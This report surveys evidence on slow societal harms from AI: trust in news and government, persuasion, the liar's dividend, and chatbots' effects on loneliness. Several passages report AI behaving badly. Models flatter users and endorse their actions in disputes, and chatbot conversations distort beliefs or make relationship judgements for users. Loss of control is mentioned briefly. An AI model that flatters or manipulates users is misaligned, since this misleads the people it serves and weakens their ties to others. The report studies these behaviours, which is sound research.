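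Three kinds of evidence would help to distinguish a real decline from a panic. A real decline should appear in measures that researchers used before the technology arrived, because researchers who ask new questions tend to find new problems. It should be larger where people use the technology more, after accounting for other differences between users and non-users. And it should affect what people do, as well as what they think of one another. In a panic, concern might rise with press coverage while behaviour stayed much the same.

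Suppose some courts start drafting rulings with AI in 2027 and similar courts start in 2031. Researchers count how often appeal judges send rulings back because the reasons are inadequate. If the rate rises from 2027 in the early group and only from 2031 in the late group, AI is a plausible cause. If it rises in both groups from 2027, something else is probably responsible. Researchers could also test this by removing AI, but the result would be ambiguous if the rate stayed high. AI might never have been the cause, or clerks might have lost skills they could not quickly regain.

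Critics of an earlier technology weren't necessarily wrong just because society survived it. Cars did kill many people, and they became safer partly because people worried enough to demand better cars and traffic laws.

### Whether the worst outcome should come first

People who worry most about extinction often accept that AI also causes slower harms, but give them lower priority. Hinton expressed this view when he said Gebru's concerns were not "existentially serious". The argument depends on whether people could recover from the harm. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". A country whose courts have deteriorated can appoint better judges and train new clerks, but after human extinction nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

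This argument depends on an assumption about how long humanity would otherwise last, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose slow erosion has a 50% chance of making everyone's life 10% worse for fifty years, and loss of control has a 1% chance of causing extinction. Let a "world-year" be one year of life, at its present quality, for everyone alive. The expected loss from erosion is 0.5 × 0.1 × 50, or 2.5 world-years. The expected loss from extinction is the same if humanity would otherwise last 250 years at its present size. If humanity would last only 100 years, the expected loss from extinction is one world-year, and erosion is the larger problem. If it would last 10,000 years, the expected loss from extinction is 100 world-years, forty times that from erosion.

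The answer therefore depends on how much weight to give people who do not exist yet. *Longtermism*, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions, gives them enough weight to make extinction by far the greater concern. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to this kind of calculation. They note that a figure such as 1% would come from experts' personal judgements about something that has never happened, whereas the odds of a coin toss come from repeated trials. They also think the calculation leaves out moral views on which no amount of benefit elsewhere can justify violating someone's basic rights.

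Loi and colleagues suspect that longtermists pay too little attention to harms with complicated causes. In their example, human rights violations weaken a democracy, which is then less able to coordinate and fails to deal with an existential threat. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI. They admit that more research would be needed to show how common such biases are.

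Like the risk factors that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe, this route could matter a lot even to someone who accepts the arithmetic. If weaker institutions raised the chance of extinction from 1% to 1.1%, the expected loss in the 10,000-year case would grow by 10 world-years, four times the direct loss from erosion. These numbers are invented, but anyone using the severity argument to dismiss slow harms would first have to show that they have little effect on the worst risks.

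A harm's priority also doesn't determine how it should be classified. A hospital treats heart attacks before arthritis, but its doctors still diagnose arthritis and study its causes. Some slow harms are also not recoverable. If *Gradual Disempowerment* is right, people could permanently lose influence without any sudden event, so the severity argument would make that slow harm a high priority.

### Ordinary risk analysis

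Sætra and Danaher proposed in 2023 that the two camps replace much of their dispute with the risk analysis that large organisations already use. An analyst estimates how likely each harm is and how serious it would be, then plots it on a grid. They tentatively rate bias as extremely likely, with a lower overall impact than extinction through runaway AI, which they rate as unlikely but very high in impact. The organisation can accept each risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it.

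Sætra and Danaher compare this to a chemical company that has to prevent spills now and prepare for long-term changes that could end its business. Their examples also include a risk between bias and runaway AI, in which people gradually lose control over water and electricity systems that have come to rely on AI. A slow harm can therefore be placed on the grid without a new theory or group of specialists.

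The method works poorly for harms that are not single events. If officials reviewed trust in the courts each year, they might find that a decline was almost certain but that one year's damage was slight, and rate the risk as minor. After twenty years, the courts could be in serious trouble. Officials could avoid this by assessing all twenty years together, but they would have to know in advance that the harm accumulates. The grid also places each risk separately, so, like the lists, it can hide how one harm makes another worse.

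Sætra and Danaher recognise that some critics would reject the exercise altogether, because they see choosing which risks to measure as political. Still, the proposal would make many disagreements more precise. Two people who put slow erosion in different places on the grid would have to say whether they disagree about its likelihood or its impact, and over what period.

### Harms already under way

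Gebru has argued that AI is damaging society now. In March 2023, she and three of her co-authors on an earlier paper about the dangers of language models responded to an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. They pointed to worker exploitation, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands, and held the companies building AI responsible. Synthetic media and concentrated power affect whole societies, so "present" harms have always included more than bias against individuals.

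AlgorithmWatch has investigated a similar range of problems, including the answers chatbots gave voters about elections in Germany and Switzerland, discrimination, data centres and the conditions of people who train AI. It also develops methods for assessing how a system affects fundamental rights. Loi and colleagues accept that long-term risks are real, but think the best way to prepare is to hold companies and governments to account today, so that society has institutions able to deal with whatever comes later.

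Loi and colleagues' criticism of distant, abstract risks can be extended to the word "gradual", although they do not discuss it. If a council's automated system wrongly refuses a family housing, the family needs a hearing within the month. Officials who treat the refusal mainly as evidence about declining trust in public services may wait years for a clear trend, and the system's supplier can say that nobody has proved one. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments risk adopting bad policies if they act early and leaving people exposed to harm if they wait. This dilemma may not apply to the family's case, because the evidence that the council wronged them may already be complete.

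Bengio and colleagues' choice of scope gives some support to this worry. They limited the 2026 report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left out bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition covered. They explain that other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, will consider broader concerns. This division of labour is reasonable, but it means governments have to look elsewhere for coverage of some of the best-documented harms.

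But a label such as "gradual" need not delay action. The council can give the family a hearing while researchers study the trend, using the family's case as part of their evidence. Hoes and Gilardi also found little sign in their experiments that warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms, although they did not test warnings about gradual harms.

Legal redress also works only if someone has a complaint to make. If slow erosion usually starts with a violation of someone's rights, as in Loi and colleagues' example, enforcing those rights early could prevent most of the later damage, and a separate category would add little. But a ministry can lose its expertise by using lawful software that its staff like and that produces good briefings. AlgorithmWatch could investigate that ministry without finding a victim or a broken rule.

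## Whether AI is lowering trust in information and public life

Researchers have asked people about their trust in government and the news for decades, so there is a record from before AI. But the claim that AI is lowering trust can mean three things. Suppose a video appears to show a mayor taking a bribe. People may believe it when it is fake, or dismiss it as AI when it is genuine. After enough disputes of this kind, they may also stop trusting newspapers, courts or the government, whatever they think of the mayor.

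Establishing each of these changes requires different evidence, and a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, teaching people to spot fakes might protect an innocent mayor from fabricated evidence, but it might also make it easier for a guilty mayor to dismiss real evidence as fake.

### When lower trust is a harm

Losing trust in a person or institution is harmful only if they deserved it. Suppose a woman sees 1,000 news videos in a year, 100 of them fake. She believes 60% of the fakes and wrongly dismisses 5% of the genuine videos, so she makes 60 + 45 = 105 mistakes. The next year, after many warnings about AI, she believes only 40% of the fakes but dismisses 15% of the genuine videos. She now makes 40 + 135 = 175 mistakes, so her suspicion has left her worse informed. But if 500 of the videos had been fake each year, the same change would have cut her mistakes from 325 to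 275.

The same is true of institutions. The share of Americans who trusted the federal government fell from 77% in 1964 to 36% in 1974 (Pew Research Center, 2024). Trust fell partly because people learned that officials had misled them about the Vietnam War and Watergate. A survey that measures only trust in an institution can't show whether a decline is a harm. Researchers also need to know how reliable the institution is, or whether people can still tell reliable sources from unreliable ones (*discernment*).

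### The decline before generative AI

Nearly all of the fall in Americans' trust in their government happened before generative AI existed. The share who trust it was 77% in 1964 and had dropped to 19% when Fortune (2015) reported it, seven years before the release of ChatGPT. Pew Research Center's *Public Trust in Government* (2025) puts it at 17% in September 2025. The two-point drop since 2015 means little by itself, since polls taken in 1976 alone ranged from 33% to 40%.

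Trust in the news media has a similar history. It fell from 68% in 1972 to 32% in 2016, but had partly recovered by 2020. According to Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S*, it has since dropped from 40% to 28%. AI could have contributed to this later fall. But Gallup's *Americans' Trust in Media Remains at Trend Low* gives 32% for 2023, so eight of the twelve points had been lost within about a year of ChatGPT's release.

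Party politics explains much of the pattern. Only 8% of Republicans trust the media, compared with 51% of Democrats, and Axios' *Media trust hits new low across the political spectrum* (2025) links the widening gap to Donald Trump's election in 2016. On trust in government, *Public trust in U.S. government falls near record low, Pew finds* (2025) reports sharp reversals between the parties, with trust among Democrats down to 9%. Many people seem to think of whoever is in office when asked about "the government". Apart from any effect of fake videos, governments can also lose trust when their own algorithms fail.

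Trust has also declined outside the United States. The University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low* reports that 37% of the almost 100,000 people in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey trusted the news, the lowest share in ten years. While generative AI was spreading, trust fell in 29 of the 48 markets and held steady or rose in the other 19. These surveys rule out AI as the main cause of the long decline, but they can't rule out a smaller effect, because trust might have recovered in recent years without AI.

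### Believing more falsehoods

AI can spread more disinformation than people do even if its articles are no more convincing. In the experiment in *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025), participants rated how much they trusted fake news articles about climate, gender and vaccines. They trusted AI-written and human-written articles about equally, except that they trusted anti-vaccine articles more when AI had written them. AI's main advantage is therefore probably its lower cost, and its effect will depend on how many articles it produces and who reads them.

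The amount of AI-generated text online has grown quickly. *Regaining trust in the era of AI requires stronger norms and oversight* (Mukunda, 2026) cites a study of 65,000 English-language web articles by the company Graphite. The study classified about 5% of articles from before ChatGPT as mainly AI-generated, a share that rose to over 50% by late 2024. Another company, Ahrefs, found in April 2025 that 74% of new web pages contained AI-generated content. Ahrefs's figure is higher partly because it includes pages that AI only partly wrote.

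Such estimates depend on detection software, which makes mistakes. Suppose people wrote every article in Graphite's early 5%. If the software kept wrongly flagging human articles at that rate but caught every AI article, a reading of 50% would mean a true share of about 47%. If it also missed one AI article in ten, the true share would be about 53%. Errors of this size hardly change the result, though the software might do much worse with text that people have edited. The bigger uncertainty is how much these pages mislead readers, because unopened pages mislead no one and plenty of AI-written pages are accurate product descriptions or recipes. Mukunda asserts in the column that many AI-written articles are lies but gives no figure.

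A conversation with a chatbot may change minds more than an article does. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale before and after discussing it by text with an AI system or a human persuader. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The human persuaders, who included debating champions and professional canvassers, competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

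| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still lost by 4.1 points. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when it was forced to write at a human pace, in messages of about 50 words instead of almost 300. This also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12.

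The number of claims seems to matter more than their truth. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with opinion changes of about the same size, and participants were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was saying something false. In the experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 95.7% of the chatbot's claims passed a test of accuracy and it still changed people's minds, so it probably did not persuade mainly by lying. People persuaded by accurate facts have not come to believe a falsehood, but the danger is that an AI system with less accurate facts could be just as convincing.

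In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while talking with a canvasser from a firm that had worked for the charity raised it by about 7 pence. So AI's advantage extends to behaviour, at least for small gifts from a bonus.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Reach also limits the effect on public opinion, because the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes and participants had agreed to take part in paid research. If one voter in a hundred had such a conversation several months before an election, an effect of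 1.9 points on each of them would move average opinion by about 0.02 points. If every voter had one, average opinion would move by 1.9 points, and regular conversations might add to that.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which AI persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. Yet Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study misinformation, found that generative AI had only small effects on recent elections, which agrees with what Narayanan and Kapoor observed in 2025. It helps explain the difference that a campaign first has to get people's attention, and that most voters already have firm opinions. The election findings are good evidence against the fear that a few fake videos would decide national votes, but weaker evidence about a future in which people discuss politics with chatbots every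 week. A small effect on votes also does not imply a small effect on trust, since a fake video that changes no one's vote can still make people doubt the next video they see.

### Disbelieving true things

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this second danger the *liar's dividend*. The Brennan Center explains that people who know how realistic fakes have become will more readily believe a politician who falsely claims a genuine recording was made with AI. The politician exploits the public's knowledge of AI and doesn't need to use the technology. The harm is deliberate, but it also fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea of structure, because AI has changed what a dishonest politician can gain by lying.

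*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested this in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a real story about an embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians, two from each party. Some then saw an invented statement in which the politician called the story misinformation and claimed either that nobody can know what is true any more or that opponents were behind it. Others saw no response.

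After a written story, the first excuse raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations and the second by 0.21. In the first experiment, 32% to 34% of participants who saw an excuse said they would not support the politician, compared with 44% of those who saw none. Even voters from the other party became more favourable to the politician. But after a video, the excuses produced a significant gain in support in only one of four tests.

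Calling a story misinformation gained the politician only 0.06 standard deviations more than simply denying it, a difference that could easily be chance. This weakens the case that AI is responsible, because politicians have always been able to deny stories. To show that AI has increased the reward for lying, researchers would need to find that this difference has grown, or that excuses now work against video when they used to fail.

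*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports an early 2024 experiment with 182 people in Germany, mostly students. Participants watched a genuine clip of an American state politician slurring a speech, accompanied by the claim that the politician was drunk. They then read a statement in which the politician either called the clip a deepfake or apologised. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology, and were more inclined to think the video was manipulated.

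The experiment compared lying with apologising, and a politician who apologises for being drunk confirms the accusation. The 1.2-point gap therefore combines the benefit of lying with the damage from confessing, which may be why it looks much larger than the dividend Schiff and colleagues found. Grohmann and colleagues attribute only 0.2 of the 1.2 points to people thinking the video was fake. The experiment suggests that a false claim can make people doubt genuine footage, but it can't show whether lying works better than silence.

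There are also cases outside the laboratory. In September 2025, President Trump called a video of items thrown from the White House AI-generated after his team had indicated that it was real, according to an Associated Press report listed in *CivicBench* (2026). In Sudan, supporters of the army spread the story that Hmedti, the leader of the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that all later evidence of him was fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) cites a survey in which 378 people had seen a video of him made after his supposed death, and 47.4% of them distrusted it or were unsure about it. Other stories claimed that the man in the footage was a double or a twin, so people who wanted Hmedti dead could already dismiss the footage without mentioning AI. Calling it AI-generated was another way to dismiss it, and people can do the same with any recording.

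Watching AI-generated videos may make people doubt genuine ones, even without politicians lying. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) showed one group AI-generated videos, clearly labelled as such, and a control group videos made by people. Both groups then watched videos made by people. Those who had seen the AI videos reported more doubt that the later videos were authentic and less confidence in their own judgement. The study had only 100 participants, so it can't estimate the size of the effect precisely, but it suggests that labels on AI content don't prevent doubt from spreading to genuine content.

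Warnings can have the same result. *Echoes of Doubt* (2025) reports an experiment in which 897 Canadian adults watched videos explaining how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make political disinformation or art. Afterwards participants were more likely to call both true and false news stories false, but they were no better at telling them apart.

More specific teaching may avoid this. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) found that brief tips about particular visual flaws helped people recognise AI-generated images without making them doubt real ones. Participants judged single images with no headline or political content, which is easier than judging the news. The tips also work only while image generators make recognisable mistakes.

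### Trusting institutions less while using them more

Schiff and colleagues did not find that a politician's false claim lowered general trust in the media compared with silence, and the other experiment on politicians' excuses did not find that it did so compared with an apology. When Schiff and colleagues compared false claims with an apology, however, trust in the media was 0.12 standard deviations higher after the apology. They suggest that an apology may raise trust by confirming what journalists reported. A single lie about AI therefore seems to protect the liar without doing much damage to trust in the media. The theory of slow erosion concerns repeated lies, which Schiff and colleagues did not test.

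The most informative experiment on institutions comes from *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026), which was conducted with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. In early 2025, the newspaper invited subscribers and website visitors to take a quiz, and 17,199 people took it. About half had to say which pictures in three pairs were AI-generated. They got 28% of answers right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. The others had to say in which countries real pictures had been taken, and got 88% right.

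The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations and lowered overall trust in outlets and platforms by 0.05. Trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell too. Yet among readers whose behaviour the researchers could track, those who took the AI quiz visited the newspaper's pages 2.5% more often over the next three days. After five months, they were also 1.1 percentage points more likely to have kept their subscriptions. Because nearly all subscribers stayed anyway, this small difference meant about a third fewer people left.

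Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple model. AI makes every source less certain, including a good newspaper, but a good newspaper can limit the damage by checking pictures. Readers trust it less than before but value it more, because the alternatives have worsened more. If this is right, surveys could show falling trust in the news even while readers rely more on careful journalism.

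The result may not apply to most people. About 94% of participants already subscribed to the newspaper, and the extra visits came from its heaviest readers, with no effect among the lightest. Someone who gets news from videos made by strangers may have no trusted newspaper to return to. The effect on attitudes also seems to have been temporary, since a survey of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no remaining difference in concern about misinformation.

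Mukunda predicts that a flood of AI content will send the public back to known institutions and named experts. News habits don't yet support this prediction. GIJN's *‘Unsettled Time’* (2026), a summary of the Reuters Institute's findings, describes growing use of social media, video creators and AI chatbots alongside falling interest in news, although readers still value impartial reporting. Press Gazette (2026) reports that 12% of people in a group of major markets used TikTok for news in 2026, up from 1% in 2020.

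This shift also makes it hard to measure how much traffic news publishers lose to AI. A chatbot that answers a question about the news may replace a visit to the newspaper that reported it. But a publisher whose visits fell by 20% might have lost half of those visits to TikTok. To find AI's share, researchers would have to compare similar searches with and without an AI answer and count how often people went on to the original article. The loss could matter for trust even if readers never noticed it, because a newspaper with less income has fewer reporters to check whether a video is real.

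### What would show that AI is the cause

Much of the research on this subject contains no measurements. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed studies published up to the end of 2024. Of those on social cohesion, which there includes misinformation and the weakening of trust, 64% were conceptual. The experiments since then are better evidence, but most measure attitudes within minutes of a single video, quiz or statement. The surveys cover decades but have no comparison group. Neither is well suited to showing whether AI slowly erodes trust.

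A long panel study would interview the same people every year and record what synthetic media they see and which sources they use. It would also test them each time on new real and fake stories, so that researchers could distinguish justified suspicion from a declining ability to tell real from fake. But a panel alone would not establish whether seeing fakes causes distrust, because people who already distrust the news may seek out the places where fakes circulate.

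Researchers would therefore also need differences in exposure that people did not choose, as in the comparison of courts that start using AI in different years. A platform might introduce AI-generated videos a year earlier in one region than in a similar one. But the method works less well for information than for courts, where a judge's use of AI mostly affects the people in that court. A fake video from one region, and the news that such fakes exist, would soon reach the other. The two regions would then look alike even if AI had harmed both, so the study would tend to underestimate the effect. A staggered launch across regions that speak different languages would reduce this problem, but their politics and news habits would also differ more.

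## Whether AI is weakening ties between people

People can lose touch with one another even if they still trust newspapers and courts. Suppose a woman quarrels with her sister. She might once have phoned a friend, who might have taken the sister's side. Instead she describes the quarrel to a chatbot, which tells her that her anger is understandable. She feels better and puts off apologising. If millions of people did this for years, they would have fewer friends to call on and more unresolved quarrels, and they might find it harder to cooperate.

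The argument that AI is weakening ties between people consists of three claims: AI replaces some contact with people, agreeable answers make users less willing to repair disagreements, and these changes together weaken social cohesion. Researchers have tested the first two in experiments lasting up to four weeks, but the third is still a prediction.

### A month with a chatbot

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial of chatbot use and loneliness (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal prompts, impersonal prompts or any topic). The table gives the main results published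 in March 2025, adjusted for participants' starting scores.

| Outcome | Neutral voice, compared with text | Expressive voice, compared with text | Personal topics, compared with any topic | Longer daily use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people (0–5) | None reported | +0.03, not significant | None reported | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |

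Participants were randomly assigned a chatbot version and topic, but they chose how long to talk. Those who talked more ended the month lonelier and socialised less than people who had started with similar scores but talked less. The chatbot may have isolated them, or something else may have caused both the isolation and the longer use. For example, a participant whose marriage broke up in the second week might have become lonelier, gone out less and talked to the chatbot more.

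Even the comparisons between versions are not purely experimental, because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for daily use, which averaged 4.35 minutes with text and 6.16 with the expressive voice. If a voice led people to talk for longer, and that made them lonelier, the adjustment would hide some of the harm. In any case, the differences in loneliness are tiny compared with the spread in participants' initial scores, which had a standard deviation of 0.77.

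The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the time of year could explain both declines.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report another four-week trial, with 2,028 British adults. They adjusted a model's internal workings to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user, for example by joking and simulating emotion. People who talked to the warmer versions were sadder when conversations ended than people who talked to the colder ones, by 6 points on a 100-point scale. Yet the two groups had about the same social health, a combined measure of loneliness and social connection (estimated difference 0.04 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval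 −0.02 to 0.10).

This makes a large average effect of warmth over a month unlikely. It does not rule out an effect of AI use itself, since both groups used AI. Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants came to like the AI less while becoming sadder to leave it. They estimate that the warmer versions caused one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people who used them.

### Two weeks without one

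Taking AI away from people who already use it is a more direct way to test whether it replaces human contact. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the main services. Few participants used AI mainly for company, and 84% said they used it most often for productivity.

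Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations more than one day did, enough to move an average participant to about the 46th percentile of loneliness. The difference remained two weeks after the trial ended. People in the two-week group also saw others in person more, while their working hours did not change detectably. Some asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT. But emotional state and general well-being did not improve detectably. When people in the two-week group described how their social lives had changed, about as many reported little or no change as reported an improvement.

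The trial's results should be read with caution. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness. Zhao and colleagues also recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded those who found it hardest to do without. And 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, which stood to earn a much larger bonus. If the two-week dropouts resembled those who stayed in their group, the one-day dropouts would need to have improved by roughly 0.4 standard deviations more than those who stayed in theirs to cancel the whole effect. That difference is possible but large, and a reanalysis that accounted for dropout gave similar results.

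If AI replaces human contact, the effects could build up over years, which a two-week trial can't show. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, users who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. But users chose how much to chat, and all three measures were taken at the same time, so these results can't show which came first.

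### Flattery and apologies

A chatbot can also affect relationships that it does not replace. Many models show *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with users too readily or flatter them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Other forum users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the posters' actions in 51% of cases on average.

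Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with either a flattering or an unflattering chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering one felt about a point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point, or about 10%, less willing to make amends, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel, and flattery reduced their willingness to make amends by 28% and 21%. Participants still tended to rate flattering answers as better and to trust them more, which gives companies a reason to keep offering them.

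The experiments measured what people were willing to do just after reading the answers, not whether they later apologised. In the imagined quarrels, the unflattering answer agreed with the forum's verdict that the participant was wrong, so the difference between the groups combines any harm from flattery with any benefit from criticism. Cheng and colleagues found in their 2025 preprint that the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and this omission may cause part of the harm.

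*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that some of the difference Cheng and colleagues found may have come from useful criticism in their comparison group, though blaming someone is not the same as refusing to apologise.

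Ibrahim and colleagues did find an effect from longer use in a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, in which those assigned a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times. Users of the flattering version rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. They were also nearly as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as close friends and family, but they spent no less time with other people.

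Better training could make chatbots less sycophantic, as part of existing work on making AI serve its users' interests. It would not prevent the replacement of human contact that Zhao and colleagues found, because people can also turn to an honest and useful assistant instead of calling someone. Replacement is therefore a better example of a slow harm that may need its own remedy than flattery is.

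### When AI helps

AI can also make people feel less lonely. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, reports that people who talked to a chatbot once a day for a week felt less lonely after each session. On most days, they were also less lonely than a control group. Loneliness fell in the control group too, so taking part in the study probably explains some of the improvement.

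A longer comparison was less favourable to chatbots. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, some talked to a chatbot designed to be supportive, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. The two studies are compatible, because someone can feel better after each conversation without becoming less lonely over time. A chatbot may still be useful to someone who has nobody to text in the middle of the night.

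AI companions are not necessarily hard to give up, either. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion.

AI could also bring people together by helping them talk to each other. Zhao and colleagues cite research by Tessler and co-authors (2024), published in *Science*, on AI that helps people find common ground in democratic deliberation, and earlier work by Argyle and co-authors on improving political conversations online. For example, neighbours who disagree about a new road might each explain their view to an AI system, which would draft a statement they could all accept. Each neighbour would have to deal with what the others think, which is almost the reverse of the quarrel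 between the sisters.

But people can agree on a statement without forming a tie. The neighbours might accept the draft and still avoid one another, or come to rely on the system and never learn to settle a dispute themselves. To find out, researchers would need to return a year later and check whether people who had used the system handled their next disagreement better than similar neighbours who had met without it.

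### How often conversations go wrong

Experiments can show how a chatbot might affect its users, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic. The study looked for signs that a conversation might disempower someone by distorting their beliefs about reality, making moral judgements for them, or taking over decisions and actions that ought to reflect their own values.

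One AI model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest on each measure as none, mild, moderate or severe. For instance, failing to correct a minor mistake counted as a mild risk of distorting someone's beliefs, while confirming a delusion counted as severe.

Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common of the three severe problems, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. "Potential" means that the conversation might not have changed what the user believed. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets taking Claude's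 advice may never come back to say so.

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of harm, compared with less than 1% of those on software. In some of the relationship conversations, Claude called a person it knew only from the user's account "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages over dozens of exchanges, and users appeared to send them almost unchanged.

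The severe rates depend on how accurate the ratings are. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this test would count a moderate case that the model called severe as a success. The model would rate 76 out of 100,000 conversations as severe for distorting beliefs. If 50 of those deserved a milder rating, about two-thirds of the severe ratings would be wrong. The count could also miss severe cases, since the first model wrongly discarded roughly a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe warning signs.

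### From conversations to cohesion

A rare problem can still affect many people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 severe conversations daily. The number of people affected depends on how those conversations are distributed. If 100 million people each had one conversation a day and all faced the same risk, about 24 million of them would have at least one severe conversation within a year. If the same 76,000 people had one every day, the total for the year would still be 76,000 people. Sharma and colleagues could not distinguish between these possibilities because they analysed each conversation separately.

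Neither total measures a change in social cohesion. Suppose one in 100 of these severe conversations ended a friendship that would otherwise have survived. That would be 760 friendships a day, or about 277,000 a year. If the 100 million users had five close friends each, all of them also users, they would share 250 million friendships and lose about 0.1% of them a year. Surveys would probably not detect this loss among the friendships that begin and end for other reasons. The net loss would be smaller if some users made new friends or if a chatbot helped others to apologise.

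A small effect on many people could matter more than a severe effect on a few. Suppose regular use of AI made everyone in the same population 0.10 standard deviations lonelier, the size of the effect Zhao and colleagues found when they took AI away. If loneliness scores followed a bell curve and 10% of people were already above some threshold for serious loneliness, the share would rise to about 11.9%, or 1.9 million more people. This assumes that the result of a two-week trial with volunteers would last and apply to everyone, which nobody has established.

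Loneliness also measures only part of social cohesion. People might have many friends within their own religious or political group and refuse to cooperate with anyone outside it. A town could lose very few friendships and still become more divided if those friendships had connected two groups. To detect this, researchers would have to ask who people turn to for help, whether those helpers belong to other groups, and how often neighbours settle disputes without going to court.

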